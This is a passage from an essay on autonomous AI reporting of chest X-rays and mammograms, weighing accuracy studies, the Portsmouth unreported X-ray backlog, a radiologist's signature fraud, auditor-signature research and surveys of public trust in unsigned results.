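The effect is larger in mass screening. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, the software missed a third of the abnormal ones. But only 1 in 1,000 of its all-clears was wrong, because 99.7% of the X-rays were normal. Clearing every X-ray unread would have been wrong about 1 time in 330.

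"Nothing found" is less reassuring for the smoker with a cough and weight loss than the average error rate for outpatients suggests, because that average includes many people who are much less likely to be ill. The software may also be less accurate for patients like the smoker. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) grouped patients by how likely their notes made a given finding, then measured how well a research model separated X-rays with and without it, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the model scored 0.848 in the quarter of patients least likely to have it and 0.725 in the quarter most likely to. Certified products may do better, but this result is a reason to doubt the table's assumption that accuracy is the same in every group.

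### Larger and newer studies

Plesner's figures for ChestLink are based on one month of X-rays and ten errors. A team in Birmingham compared the same software with 82,761 clinical reports from inpatients and outpatients. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, clinicians had called 37,048 of the X-rays normal. ChestLink cleared 9,821 of these, or 26.5%, close to the Danish 28%. It also cleared 426 X-rays on which a clinician had reported an abnormality. The team judged 15 of the disagreements clinically significant, or about 1 for every 650 X-rays cleared.

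This is reassuring, but the Birmingham comparison measured agreement with reports, not accuracy. If the clinician and the software both missed a tumour, the case counted as a success. The team also used a language-processing program to sort the reports into normal and abnormal, so some of the disagreements may be due to sorting errors.

The largest study that followed X-rays as they came in is from Moscow's health department. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues (2025) used three products to sort 575,549 routine chest examinations into "normal" and "not normal". The software called 54.8% normal, and the researchers found clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of all examinations. If these were all examinations wrongly called normal, as the group's later review treats them, about 1 in 1,090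 "normal" results had a clinically significant error.

The same review reports that the software raised no false alarms in more than half a million examinations. That is hard to believe of products tuned to flag anything doubtful, and the researchers may not have counted false alarms in the usual way. They also included age-related changes in the "not normal" group, so many apparent false alarms would count as correct results. The figure for missed disease is more useful, but it comes from people having preventive checks and is weak evidence about hospital patients. Only two of the review's 11 studies were prospective, meaning that the researchers tested the software on new patients as they arrived.

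PRAIM is nearly as large. Eisemann and colleagues, whose team included Vara staff, analysed the results of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, after excluding cancelled examinations and women with missing outcomes. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used Vara's software, compared with 5.7 when neither did. The software was decision support, so radiologists still read the mammograms it marked as normal. It also had a "safety net", which warned a radiologist who was about to dismiss a very suspicious mammogram.

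The study still offers indirect evidence about all-clears. The software marked 262,055 mammograms as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of these women, or about 1 in 5,800. The true number was probably higher, because cancers that nobody saw will emerge only in the follow-up over the next two or three years. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram marked normal and 30 seconds on one with no mark. They found cancer in about 1 in 4,300 of the women marked normal when neither radiologist used the software, but in only 1 in 7,700 when at least one did. With only 45 cases, this difference could be chance, and the two groups may have differed because radiologists chose when to use the software. A "normal" mark may also have made some radiologists look less carefully.

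Eisemann and colleagues also recalculated the results as if nobody had read the mammograms marked normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and 15% fewer women would have been called back for tests. The loss is small because radiologists using the software had found only 20 cancers among the mammograms it marked as normal. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A programme that introduced only the automatic all-clear would save the reading time but could not expect the increase in detection.

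A Spanish team tested the automatic all-clear more directly in a trial of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Mammograms that the software rated low-risk were counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. For every 1,000 women screened, cancers detected rose from 6.3 to 7.3 and recalls for further tests from 48 to 55.

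No woman in the trial depended on the software alone. The team ran standard double reading in parallel, so two radiologists also read every mammogram that the software had cleared, according to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer. This was the right way to protect the women, and it made a fair comparison possible. The trial with the strongest design so far, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in Sweden to screening with or without AI, also kept a human reader throughout. Low-risk mammograms in its AI group went to one radiologist instead of two, according to ecancer.

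### What counts as normal?

There is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Nash and colleagues point out that an X-ray that is normal for an elderly person with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young person. After an operation, the reporter has to separate expected changes from those that need urgent treatment. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to agree a definition before hospitals use autonomous reporting, and they want manufacturers to publish the criteria they used.

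The measured sensitivity of radiologists' reports depends on what counts as normal. In the Danish studies, it was 72.3% when any abnormality counted and 87.2% in the 2024 study, which ignored predefined harmless findings. Both studies used reports from January 2020, so the difference does not mean radiologists had improved. The definition also affects how useful the software seems, because a hospital that accepts minor changes as normal has more X-rays to clear. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, a Dutch study that found software could clear half of normal chest X-rays, lists the definition of normal among the factors that determine how much work a hospital saves.

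The range of findings a product checks for also matters. The products in the Moscow group's review covered from 9 to 75 kinds of abnormality. An all-clear from a product that checks for nine conditions might be accurate about those nine and still not rule out a broken rib at the edge of the picture. Even broad products miss abnormalities. The software in the 2024 Danish study missed a faint rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman at every threshold, as did the radiologist who reported the X-ray. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) warns that high accuracy on individual findings does not show that a product can safely clear a whole examination.

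The serious abnormalities that software misses are often the ones that would matter most to the smoker. In *Limitations of using artificial intelligence services to analyze chest x-ray imaging*, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy found that 22% of wrongly cleared scans had clinically significant abnormalities. Nearly half of these abnormalities were lung nodules, small round spots that are sometimes early cancers.

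A deeper problem with the 99.1% figure is that both Danish studies judged the software against what expert radiologists could see on the X-ray. If no expert could see a tumour, the X-ray counted as normal, and software that cleared it counted as correct. Sensitivity falls sharply when researchers check against something better. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* (Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues, 2023) compared 499 chest X-rays with other images of the same patients, including CT scans. The software, a Siemens product and not ChestLink, caught 83% of lung lesions, while the radiologists' written reports mentioned 52%.

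The NHS test of Google's mammography software followed women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared in that time. By this standard, the software's sensitivity was 54% and the first radiologist's was 44%. Some of those cancers were probably too small to see, or absent, at the time of screening. But a woman given an all-clear is likely to take it to mean she has no cancer, and the longer follow-up comes closer to measuring whether that is true.

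The software also lacked the patient's history, and in the 2023 study ChestLink did not process earlier X-rays either, so it could not detect that a shadow was new. In the 2024 study, Plesner's group set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports. It missed critical findings on 2.2% of the remarkable X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. The two made about as many errors, but the software's were more serious. Plesner thinks this is probably because radiologists interpret findings in light of the patient's clinical situation. If so, software without that information has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be as safe. In this study it reached that point at a sensitivity of 95.4%.

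The smoker may still need a CT scan even if the X-ray really is normal. The all-clear would then count as correct in every accuracy study, so a different threshold or a better model would not be enough.

### The case for the machine

The best argument for autonomous reporting is that the software may miss less than the person it replaces. Radiologists miss a good deal, but estimates of how much vary widely. In one study cited by *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)*, three radiologists working without AI found between 69% and 86% of suspicious lung nodules. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a software check of 25,104 X-rays that radiologists at two hospitals had already reported. The software's results differed from 5,289 of the reports, and an outside radiologist confirmed a clinically relevant miss in 47, or 0.2% of all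 the X-rays. That is a minimum, since nobody looked for errors the software had not noticed. The percentage is also low because most of the X-rays had nothing on them to miss.

Two readers also miss cancers. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen, routine screening found 106 cancers, and adding AI led to the detection of 11 more.

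The case for autonomous reporting depends on how much a radiologist adds on scans the software would clear, and the evidence is strongest on this question. In PRAIM, radiologists called back 3,067 women whose mammograms the software had marked as normal, and 45 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 68 women called back, compared with one in seven for the study as a whole. Finding those 45 cancers was a real benefit, but it also put about 3,000 healthy women through further tests and took time that radiologists could have spent on suspicious mammograms. In the 2023 Danish study, ChestLink's one critical miss was an X-ray that the radiologist had also called normal, so removing the radiologist would have made no difference to that patient.

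This argument applies only to all-clears. Software that writes complete reports, including descriptions of disease, is still somewhat behind radiologists. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 chest X-rays without knowing who or what had written them, and found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the human ones. Performance can also vary between places. SimonMed (2026), an American imaging company, says its report-writing model caught 62.6% of lung nodules before the company retrained it on its own patients' X-rays, and 80.8% afterwards.

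General chatbots are a poor guide to either kind of software. On a test of 200 radiology cases, the best models were right nearly as often as radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But when the scoring penalised confident mistakes and allowed "I don't know", radiologists scored 989 points out of 2,000 and the best model scored 758. A safe all-clear depends on recognising doubtful cases and handing them over, which the chatbots did less well than the radiologists. ChestLink does this by handing over more than 90% of hospital X-rays.

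The case for using the machine is therefore good in routine screening and health checks of people with no symptoms, where the software can plausibly match or beat a radiologist. It is weaker for the smoker, because a radiologist who missed the same faint nodule could still have acted on the weight loss.

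## What happens to a judgement when nobody qualified has to answer for it?

One argument for keeping a person behind every report is that people judge more carefully when they have to answer for the result. If so, an unsigned all-clear would tend to be worse than one a professional has signed. Autonomous reporting is too new to provide a test, but older evidence is available. Some hospitals left X-rays without a radiologist's report for years, and an American radiologist signed tens of thousands of reports on scans he had not looked at. Several countries have required auditors to sign in their own names, and psychologists have studied how accountability affects people who work with automated systems.

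### Portsmouth and Tallaght

In 2007 the radiology department at Portsmouth Hospitals NHS Trust, in southern England, had too few radiologists and stopped reporting many of its chest X-rays. According to HSJ, a journal for health service managers, the hospital assumed that other doctors, including junior ones, could interpret them. Ten years later, radiologists were still reporting the X-rays requested by general practitioners, nurses and physiotherapists, but most X-rays from the emergency department had no formal report.

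Portsmouth Hospitals NHS Trust's *Final Report of a Serious Incident Requiring Investigation* (2015) describes the case of "Mr J", who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department in May 2014 after a fall. The doctor who looked at it wrote "NAD" ("nothing abnormal detected") in his notes, and no radiologist reported it. A year later Mr J was losing weight and finding it harder to breathe, so his general practitioner sent him for another X-ray. The consultant radiologist who read it found a 5-centimetre mass in the left lung, compared the image with the one from 2014, and thought the mass might already have been visible then. A second radiologist confirmed that the 2014 image showed an abnormality. Mr J had lung cancer, and his specialist believed that surgeons might have been able to remove it if somebody had found it in 2014.

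A licensed doctor had given Mr J the all-clear, and the trust could trace and question that doctor. But the arrangement did not include a trained reporter to read the X-ray and record a conclusion in a formal report. Nobody corrected the error or told Mr J about it until a radiologist happened to look at both of his X-rays. The radiologist made an urgent referral, filed an incident report and alerted the department's manager. Within two weeks a consultant had told Mr J that the earlier X-ray might have shown the tumour, and the trust later apologised to him in writing.

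The trust's investigators recommended a formal report on every future chest X-ray from the emergency department, but their action plan asked only for a review of the policy. England's health and care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, inspected the trust in 2017 after a member of the public raised concerns. *Portsmouth Hospitals NHS Trust must review backlog x rays* reports that inspectors found 23,000 chest X-rays from the previous 12 months that no radiologist or suitably trained clinician had formally reviewed. Some junior doctors told inspectors that they had to interpret X-rays although they lacked the training and did not feel competent. The trust's own audits had found discrepancies in some readings by non-radiologists, but it had not assessed the risk to patients.

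The regulator reported three serious incidents in which patients with lung cancer suffered significant harm. The trust told HSJ that two of the three had died. The details of one of these cases match Mr J's. In the other fatal case, the notes contained no formal review of an X-ray from late 2015, and ten months later the patient's cancer had spread. The trust then checked its backlog of 30,221 X-rays, which dated back to March 2016. In 2018 HSJ reported that the trust had found four more patients who had been harmed, three of them severely. That brought the known cases to seven, but the check did not cover the policy's first nine years, so the true number could be higher.

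Verita, a consultancy that reviewed the episode, called the original decision "justifiable" given the shortage of radiologists. It argued that the number of patients harmed did not exceed the accepted error rate of a qualified radiologist, which it put at 3.5–5%. But most mistakes in reading X-rays harm nobody, so the harm the trust's check found, in about 1 in 7,600 X-rays, should be compared with the harm caused by radiologists' own misses. Verita also criticised how the trust ran the policy, saying that the radiology department had not explained the decision forcefully enough to the rest of the trust and that nobody assessed the risk as the backlog grew.

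A similar backlog had come to light in 2010 at Tallaght hospital in Dublin. Ireland's public health service, the HSE, then counted unreported X-rays across the country. Its *National Radiology Survey 2010* gives a total of 33,914 at 46 hospitals since 2008, less than 0.5% of all radiology work. These X-rays lacked a radiologist's report, though the doctors who ordered them may have looked at the images. The total does not show how many patients were harmed, and a low national share can hide a serious local problem.

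### Seventy thousand signatures

Rajashakher Reddy ran a company in Atlanta that reported scans remotely for more than a dozen hospitals, most of which had no full-time radiologist. The X-rays in Portsmouth had no radiologist's signature, but every report from Reddy's company appeared to have one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011) states that between May 2007 and January 2008, assistants not qualified to interpret scans read most of the images and wrote the reports. Reddy then signed without looking, or told his staff to sign for him with his password. Some reports received his electronic signature while he was on an aeroplane with no internet access.

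He signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months but opened images fewer than 5,900 times. That averages about 290 reports a day with no days off. If each had taken the three to four minutes that a chest X-ray takes a doctor in Leiden, he would have been reading for 14 to 19 hours a day. But each hospital would have seen only its own share of the reports.

A jury convicted Reddy of 31 counts of fraud and one of obstructing the investigation. The judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison and ordered him to repay $919,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011). Neither notice explains how investigators learned of the scheme or gives a number of patients harmed. Company representatives called the scheme an administrative issue that had not affected patient care, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Georgia Radiologist Arraigned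 on Fraud Charges*, but they had an obvious interest in saying so.

Unlike the Portsmouth X-rays, Reddy's reports had, on paper, a qualified author whom the hospitals could ring, a regulator could discipline and a patient could sue. But in most cases he could not have explained the conclusion, because no doctor had reached it. The threat of punishment did not deter him. In 2007, the year the scheme began, he was fined $85,000 after admitting that he had let assistants perform medical procedures in Alabama.

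The signature made the deception a crime that prosecutors could attribute to one person. To prove it, they relied on computer records of who had opened which images and when. Reddy had told employees to destroy these records and make new ones that showed him viewing the scans. One fraud doesn't show how most radiologists behave, but it does show that a signature can be trusted only as far as someone can check that the signer read the scan.

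In both Portsmouth and Atlanta, the people who read the images lacked the training for it. They would probably have made more errors even if everyone involved had felt fully accountable, so these cases cannot show how much accountability matters beyond skill. Auditing is a better test, because the same experts did the same work before and after a rule made them put their names to it.

### Auditors who have to give their names

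An audit is an independent check of a company's accounts. It is done by a team from an accounting firm, led by a senior member called the engagement partner. Several countries that once accepted the firm's signature alone now require the partner to sign personally.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the change in the UK. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs in the accounts that the auditor has let managers flatter the results. One sign is abnormal accruals, unusually large adjustments to profit that do not correspond to cash moving in or out. Another is a tendency for companies to reach an earnings target. Both declined after the rule took effect, according to a summary in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*. The improvement generally held up when Carcello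 and Li compared British companies with similar ones in the US and elsewhere in Europe. Audit fees also rose significantly.

The higher fees may reflect extra work. Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* quotes the researchers' suggestion that a more accountable partner may have the team carry out more checks. But the fees could also cover greater legal risk, or checks that protect the partner more than the investor. When their own regulator proposed a signature, American accounting firms warned that partners who feared personal liability would order needless procedures and consultations. A radiologist with the same fear might recommend a CT scan for almost everyone.

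The US adopted a weaker rule. Since 31 January 2017, accounting firms have had to name the partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report becomes public. The report still carries only the firm's signature. In *What's in a Name?*, which shares an author with the British study, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) examined the rule's first few months and found that several measures of quality were higher than in the previous year. They then compared companies affected by the rule with two groups that were not: companies that had already identified the partner at their shareholder meetings, and those whose audit reports came out just before the rule began. The rule made no statistically significant difference on eight of nine measures. The exception was that companies became quicker to recognise bad news in their accounts. A large effect on the other eight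 measures is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion. It found significantly better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the first year, but it compared that year with the one before. Cunningham and colleagues found similar improvements with the same comparison, but after adding the comparison groups they could not confidently attribute most of the improvements to the rule. Investors seem to have taken little notice, since early studies found no significant market reaction when firms filed the forms, according to *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024).

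The British and American results could differ because signing matters more than being named. The US regulator had argued that "the act of signing itself" has a psychological effect, and a form on a website probably has less. Dutch evidence counts against this explanation, because Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, detected no substantial change in quality when partners there had to start signing.

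Auditors in these countries already worked under their firms' internal reviews and, in the US, under close regulation and a constant risk of lawsuits. Adding a name to these controls may make little difference, as the accounting firms argued. The studies therefore give some idea of what a signature adds when other controls are strong, but they are a poor guide to what happens when a hospital removes the expert along with the signature.

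Naming one person could weaken other controls. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market*, a theoretical paper, notes that partners share a reputation when only the firm's name appears. Once the public can link a bad audit to one partner, the colleague who is supposed to monitor that partner has less to lose. The paper finds the overall effect on quality uncertain and suggests changing incentives within the firm or adding outside monitoring. The hospitals that bought reports from Reddy may have had the same problem if a qualified name at the bottom made checking seem unnecessary.

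### Does accountability make people check the machine?

Experiments can separate the effects of accountability and skill more cleanly than a change in the law can. Several of them concern automation bias, which may lead people to follow a wrong instruction from an automated system or to miss a problem because the system didn't alert them to it. A radiologist who stops looking because the software marked an X-ray as normal would be making the second error.

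Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in simulated flights where the automated systems sometimes failed. The researchers made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on it. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers experiments with students as well as commercial pilots, reports the same pattern. Comparisons based on feeling accountable are weaker than they look because the researchers did not assign that feeling at random. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case a new accountability rule would not make careless pilots more careful.

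Imposed accountability has worked better on students than on professional pilots. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias in students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates used an automated aid to identify enemies in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Pilots may have responded less because they already have a sense of responsibility that an experimenter can do little to increase. Radiologists and auditors are more like the pilots in this respect.

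In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision, and do not know what their audience wants to hear. People who have already committed to a decision tend to concentrate on defending it. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins credits Tetlock's experiments with showing that accountability can reduce some biases and promote more complex thought, but notes that most of the research concerns people dealing with other people.

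On this account, the prospect of a lawsuit is a poor way to improve a report, because a lawsuit comes after the radiologist has committed to a conclusion and depends more on how the patient fared than on how the radiologist reasoned. A referrer who may ring to ask why the report does not recommend a CT scan is closer to the audience Lerner and Tetlock had in mind, as is a colleague who regularly reviews a sample of reports. Radiologists may also become more defensive if the hospital keeps the software's output on record, where a lawyer could later find it.

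### From people to software

Software does not get tired or try harder when somebody is watching, so an unchanged program gives the same X-ray the same score every time. The studies of auditors and pilots are therefore little guide to how accurately a machine reads scans, which has to be judged from tests of the software itself.

What happened in Portsmouth is even an argument for autonomous reporting. Some of the doctors who interpreted X-rays there lacked the training to do so, and software as sensitive as ChestLink was in Denmark might well have sent Mr J's first X-ray to a radiologist. But it would not have solved the shortage of radiologists, because ChestLink leaves most hospital X-rays for them to read.

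Software cannot object to how a hospital uses it. A doctor who has to read X-rays without training can refuse or complain, and under professional guidance, staff should not sign for work outside their competence. If a hospital runs a program on patients unlike those it was tested on, the program will usually keep producing scores, and somebody else has to notice the problem. Portsmouth also shows the danger of relying too much on professional objections, since the regulator heard the junior doctors' doubts only in the tenth year of the policy.

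Errors may also be harder to discover. Mr J's radiologist found the earlier miss because a second X-ray needed a report and the first was there for comparison. Under autonomous reporting, a radiologist could make that comparison only if the software flagged the second X-ray. The software is also more likely to repeat its own mistake than a second person is to repeat a colleague's, at least while the tumour looks much the same. But discovering an error could do more good. The Portsmouth investigators proposed better teaching for emergency doctors, which helps only the doctors who attend and remember it. A company that corrected a fault in its software could protect every later patient, provided hospitals reported the errors they found.

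The evidence about people who escape scrutiny applies just as much to those who run the software. They choose its threshold, which patients' X-rays it may clear, and how many of its all-clears a radiologist checks afterwards. Each choice can save money or staff time in ways that harm patients. Portsmouth adopted its policy because it was short of radiologists, and Reddy used assistants who cost a fraction of a radiologist's pay. A hospital under the same pressure could relax a threshold a little each year without any reporter making a careless decision.

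Keeping good records is not enough either. Portsmouth's audits had found discrepancies, an investigation had identified the cause of Mr J's delayed diagnosis, and the risk register listed concerns about the department. But the practice continued until the regulator used its urgent powers to require weekly reports on the backlog and told the trust to assess the harm and notify any patients affected. By December 2017 the trust had cleared nearly half of the backlog, according to HSJ.

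The regulator had also found serious reporting problems at Worcester and Kettering, and it then asked every acute hospital trust in England for similar information. Four more trusts reported significant backlogs at the end of 2017. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC calls for action to address variation in radiology reporting timescales* (2018) states that these four had to explain how they were dealing with their backlogs, and that all of them had cleared or significantly reduced them by July 2018. This is the regulator's account of its own success, and some of the trusts might have acted anyway. Even so, it suggests that an organisation can be held accountable for a whole service without a named person being responsible for each result, much as laboratories are for blood results released by a machine.

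## Do people trust a result less when nobody stands behind it?

A hospital may be able to answer for its reporting service as a whole, but patients still have to decide whether to act on each result. The smoker who receives the message "the system found nothing" might stop worrying, or might ask the general practitioner for another test. Surveys mostly find that people are less willing to accept an AI's conclusions when no clinician checks them. It is harder to tell whether this is because they want somebody to answer for the result or because they expect more mistakes.

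### Relying on a result and taking someone's word for it

Philosophers disagree about what trust in a medical result involves. One view, which could be called the accuracy account, is that trusting a result means relying on it to be correct. The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy, compared with the alternatives, should be a central concern for anyone who wants people to trust a medical system. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has written that if trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model should count as trustworthy. The smoker would then have no reason to trust a machine's all-clear less than a radiologist's if both were wrong equally often about similar patients.

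In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) quotes both writers and thinks they leave something out. Suppose a thief watches a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month, and plans a burglary for the following Monday. The thief relies on the homeowner to leave on time, but it would be odd to say the thief trusts her. A chronically ill patient whose doctor has supported him for 15 years relies on the doctor in a different way when his pain gets worse.

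Several philosophers have tried to explain how trust differs from reliance. Annette Baier held that trusting someone means relying on their good will, not just their habits. Russell Hardin thought that trust requires a belief that the other person takes your interests into account because they are yours. He said he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" in the usual sense, even one designed to serve his interests, although he might rely on it heavily. Katherine Hawley based trust on commitments instead of motives. In her view, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. Her account suits radiology better, because patients rarely meet the reporter and cannot judge that person's good will, but can still expect whoever signed the report to have looked at the scan.

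Richard Moran reached a similar view by considering how one person tells another something. A thermometer reading is evidence whose value depends only on how well it tracks the temperature. A speaker also gives an assurance by accepting responsibility for the truth of what they say, and the listener can hold them to it. On this account, a machine's all-clear may be excellent evidence, but nobody has accepted responsibility for its truth. Hatherley makes the related point that if an AI system's wrong diagnosis led to an avoidable death, it would make no sense to blame the system, so people would blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that patients can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it.

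Even when a radiologist reads the smoker's X-ray, the general practitioner gives the smoker the assurance. With autonomous reporting, the general practitioner could still say "your X-ray was clear", but would not be passing on a colleague's judgement. The general practitioner would be vouching for a service, and would probably know its accuracy only from the hospital or the company that sold the software.

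In 2021, Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied to Hatherley's conclusion, arguing that trust need not depend on human motives. In their account, a doctor trusts a medical AI system by relying on it with little monitoring of whatever makes it trustworthy. People treat a great deal of technology this way, but this kind of trust does not give the patient anyone to turn to when the technology fails, which is what the assurance account is about.

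Another reply is that patients trust institutions as well as people. Hatherley sets this kind of trust aside, which is a large omission for scan reporting, since the smoker knows the hospital's name but probably not the radiologist's. Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, agrees that AI cannot be trusted as a caregiver can, because it is "something" and not "someone", but thinks trust can shift to the wider system of designers, hospitals and regulators, as long as some person or body stands behind each decision. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) also notes that organisations can have obligations to patients even though a model holds no licence.

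Suppose a hospital replaced its radiologists with an equally accurate machine and told patients so. If patients care only about accuracy, they should trust the results as much as before. If they want a person's assurance, they should trust the results less. If an institution's assurance is enough, their trust should depend on whether the hospital visibly takes responsibility.

Philosophers offer these accounts mainly to explain what trust is and when it makes sense, so a survey cannot refute them. A survey can show what matters to patients, but only if it separates a radiologist's accountability from their effect on accuracy. A radiologist who reads a scan answers for the result and also provides another chance to catch a mistake, so a patient who cares only about accuracy could still want one.

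### What patients and the public say

In a poll of 1,021 British adults commissioned by the Royal College of Radiologists, only 5% backed fully autonomous AI, while 36% backed AI that works independently with a clinician reviewing its work later. With later review, a patient might act on a result before any clinician had seen the scan, much as people having work health checks do in Vilnius. But four in five respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, and only 13% thought radiologists should use no AI tools, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Half of Brits unfamiliar with AI in NHS*.

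The College represents the doctors whom autonomous reporting would replace, but a university poll also found that many people want a professional to review what AI decides. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) describes a March survey that asked 2,093 adults when, if ever, they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional reviewing them. More than a third (36%) said that a professional would always have to review the decisions. Another 23% would be comfortable once AI was proven to be as accurate as professionals, and 23% once it was proven to be more accurate. People could choose both answers, so at most 46% accepted either kind of proof, which is much lower than we should expect if accuracy were all that mattered to people.

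People can want a professional to review AI's decisions without opposing its use. Among people aged 65 and over, 47% said a professional would always have to review AI's decisions, compared with 21% of those aged 18 to 24. Yet 36% of the older group opposed the NHS using AI to help with clinical decisions at all, compared with 49% of the younger group.

The same survey asked whom people would hold most responsible if doctors used AI to examine scans and a problem was missed. The most common answer, at 34%, was the doctor or other professional using the AI. Another 24% chose the hospital or NHS trust that introduced it, 10% the regulators and 6% the company that developed it, while 20% thought nobody was mainly responsible and the blame should be shared. With autonomous reporting, there would be no professional using the AI to hold responsible. But the 24% who already look first to the hospital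 or trust give some support to the idea that an institution can stand behind a result.

People with symptoms may feel differently from the general public because they have more to lose from a wrong all-clear. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* surveyed 1,534 patients at a breast clinic for people with symptoms. While 61% agreed to a radiologist and an AI tool both reading their mammogram, 66.9% objected to AI as the only reader. When asked to suppose that AI was more accurate, 66.1% still preferred to have a radiologist review. The two questions were not identical, but the similar figures suggest that the promise of greater accuracy changed few patients' minds.

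Attitudes to AI in breast screening also vary between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* cites a Swedish study that found strong support for fully autonomous AI, although women there trusted a doctor working with AI most. Studies in the UK, the Netherlands and Italy found less support for AI working alone. In *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, a study based on interviews and discussion, most women of screening age wanted radiologists to read mammograms without any help from AI. Software cannot vouch for a result in any country, so the lack of a person's assurance cannot explain the difference by itself. Swedish women may have more confidence in the screening programme that would run the software, or the researchers may have asked different questions.

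For *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), the Health Foundation, a charity, asked 8,000 members of the UK public in the summer of 2025 whether they would be happy for the NHS to use AI for six tasks. It told half of them that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that staff were not expected to. Support was markedly lower without the checks, especially for diagnosis and treatment. Even with checks, only 50% were happy for AI to choose their treatment and 35% were not. In a separate question that made people choose between two aims, 70% put human checks on AI's results ahead of getting test results as quickly as possible.

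This is good evidence that people want checks, but not that they want someone to be accountable for the result. A staff member who checks a decision might catch an error, so the group without checks had reason to expect worse care. The question also left out whether the person checking would sign the result or have to explain it.

Most people answer such surveys with little knowledge of the technology. In March and April 2026, the polling company Ipsos ran workshops for the Health Foundation in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, which gave people more time to think. Participants heard from experts and discussed real uses of AI, and the findings went to the UK's national commission on healthcare AI. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports 78 participants, while the UK government's summary of the commission's evidence reports 75.

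Accuracy was the workshop participants' highest priority. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time, which is a higher standard than matching a radiologist at the end of a long list of scans. They also saw human oversight as an important safeguard, particularly for diagnosis, and wanted clear accountability and continuous monitoring. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combined the workshops with polling and found that people regard both accuracy and human oversight as essential. The word "safeguard" suggests that participants valued the human partly as a way to prevent errors, which fits an explanation based on accuracy.

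Some smaller groups cared more about having a person they could contact. The government's summary also covers online discussions with 26 people: 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. They cared more about who would be accountable for harm than about a technical explanation of how a system works. All three groups wanted the option of speaking to a person and expected AI to support professional judgement, not replace it. Twenty-six people cannot represent the public, but the organisers chose them because surveys and consultations often miss people like them. A citizens' jury of 24 people in Ireland also concluded that AI in healthcare should always work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

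### Experiments that vary accuracy and responsibility

The clearest way to separate people's wish for accuracy from their wish for someone to be responsible would be to vary one while keeping the other the same. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) came close in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a survey of 1,027 Danish adults. Each person made 12 choices between three imaginary AI systems, which differed in six ways, including how well they performed, how far someone could explain their decisions, and whether a physician or the system was responsible for the final decision. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one contributed to people's choices.

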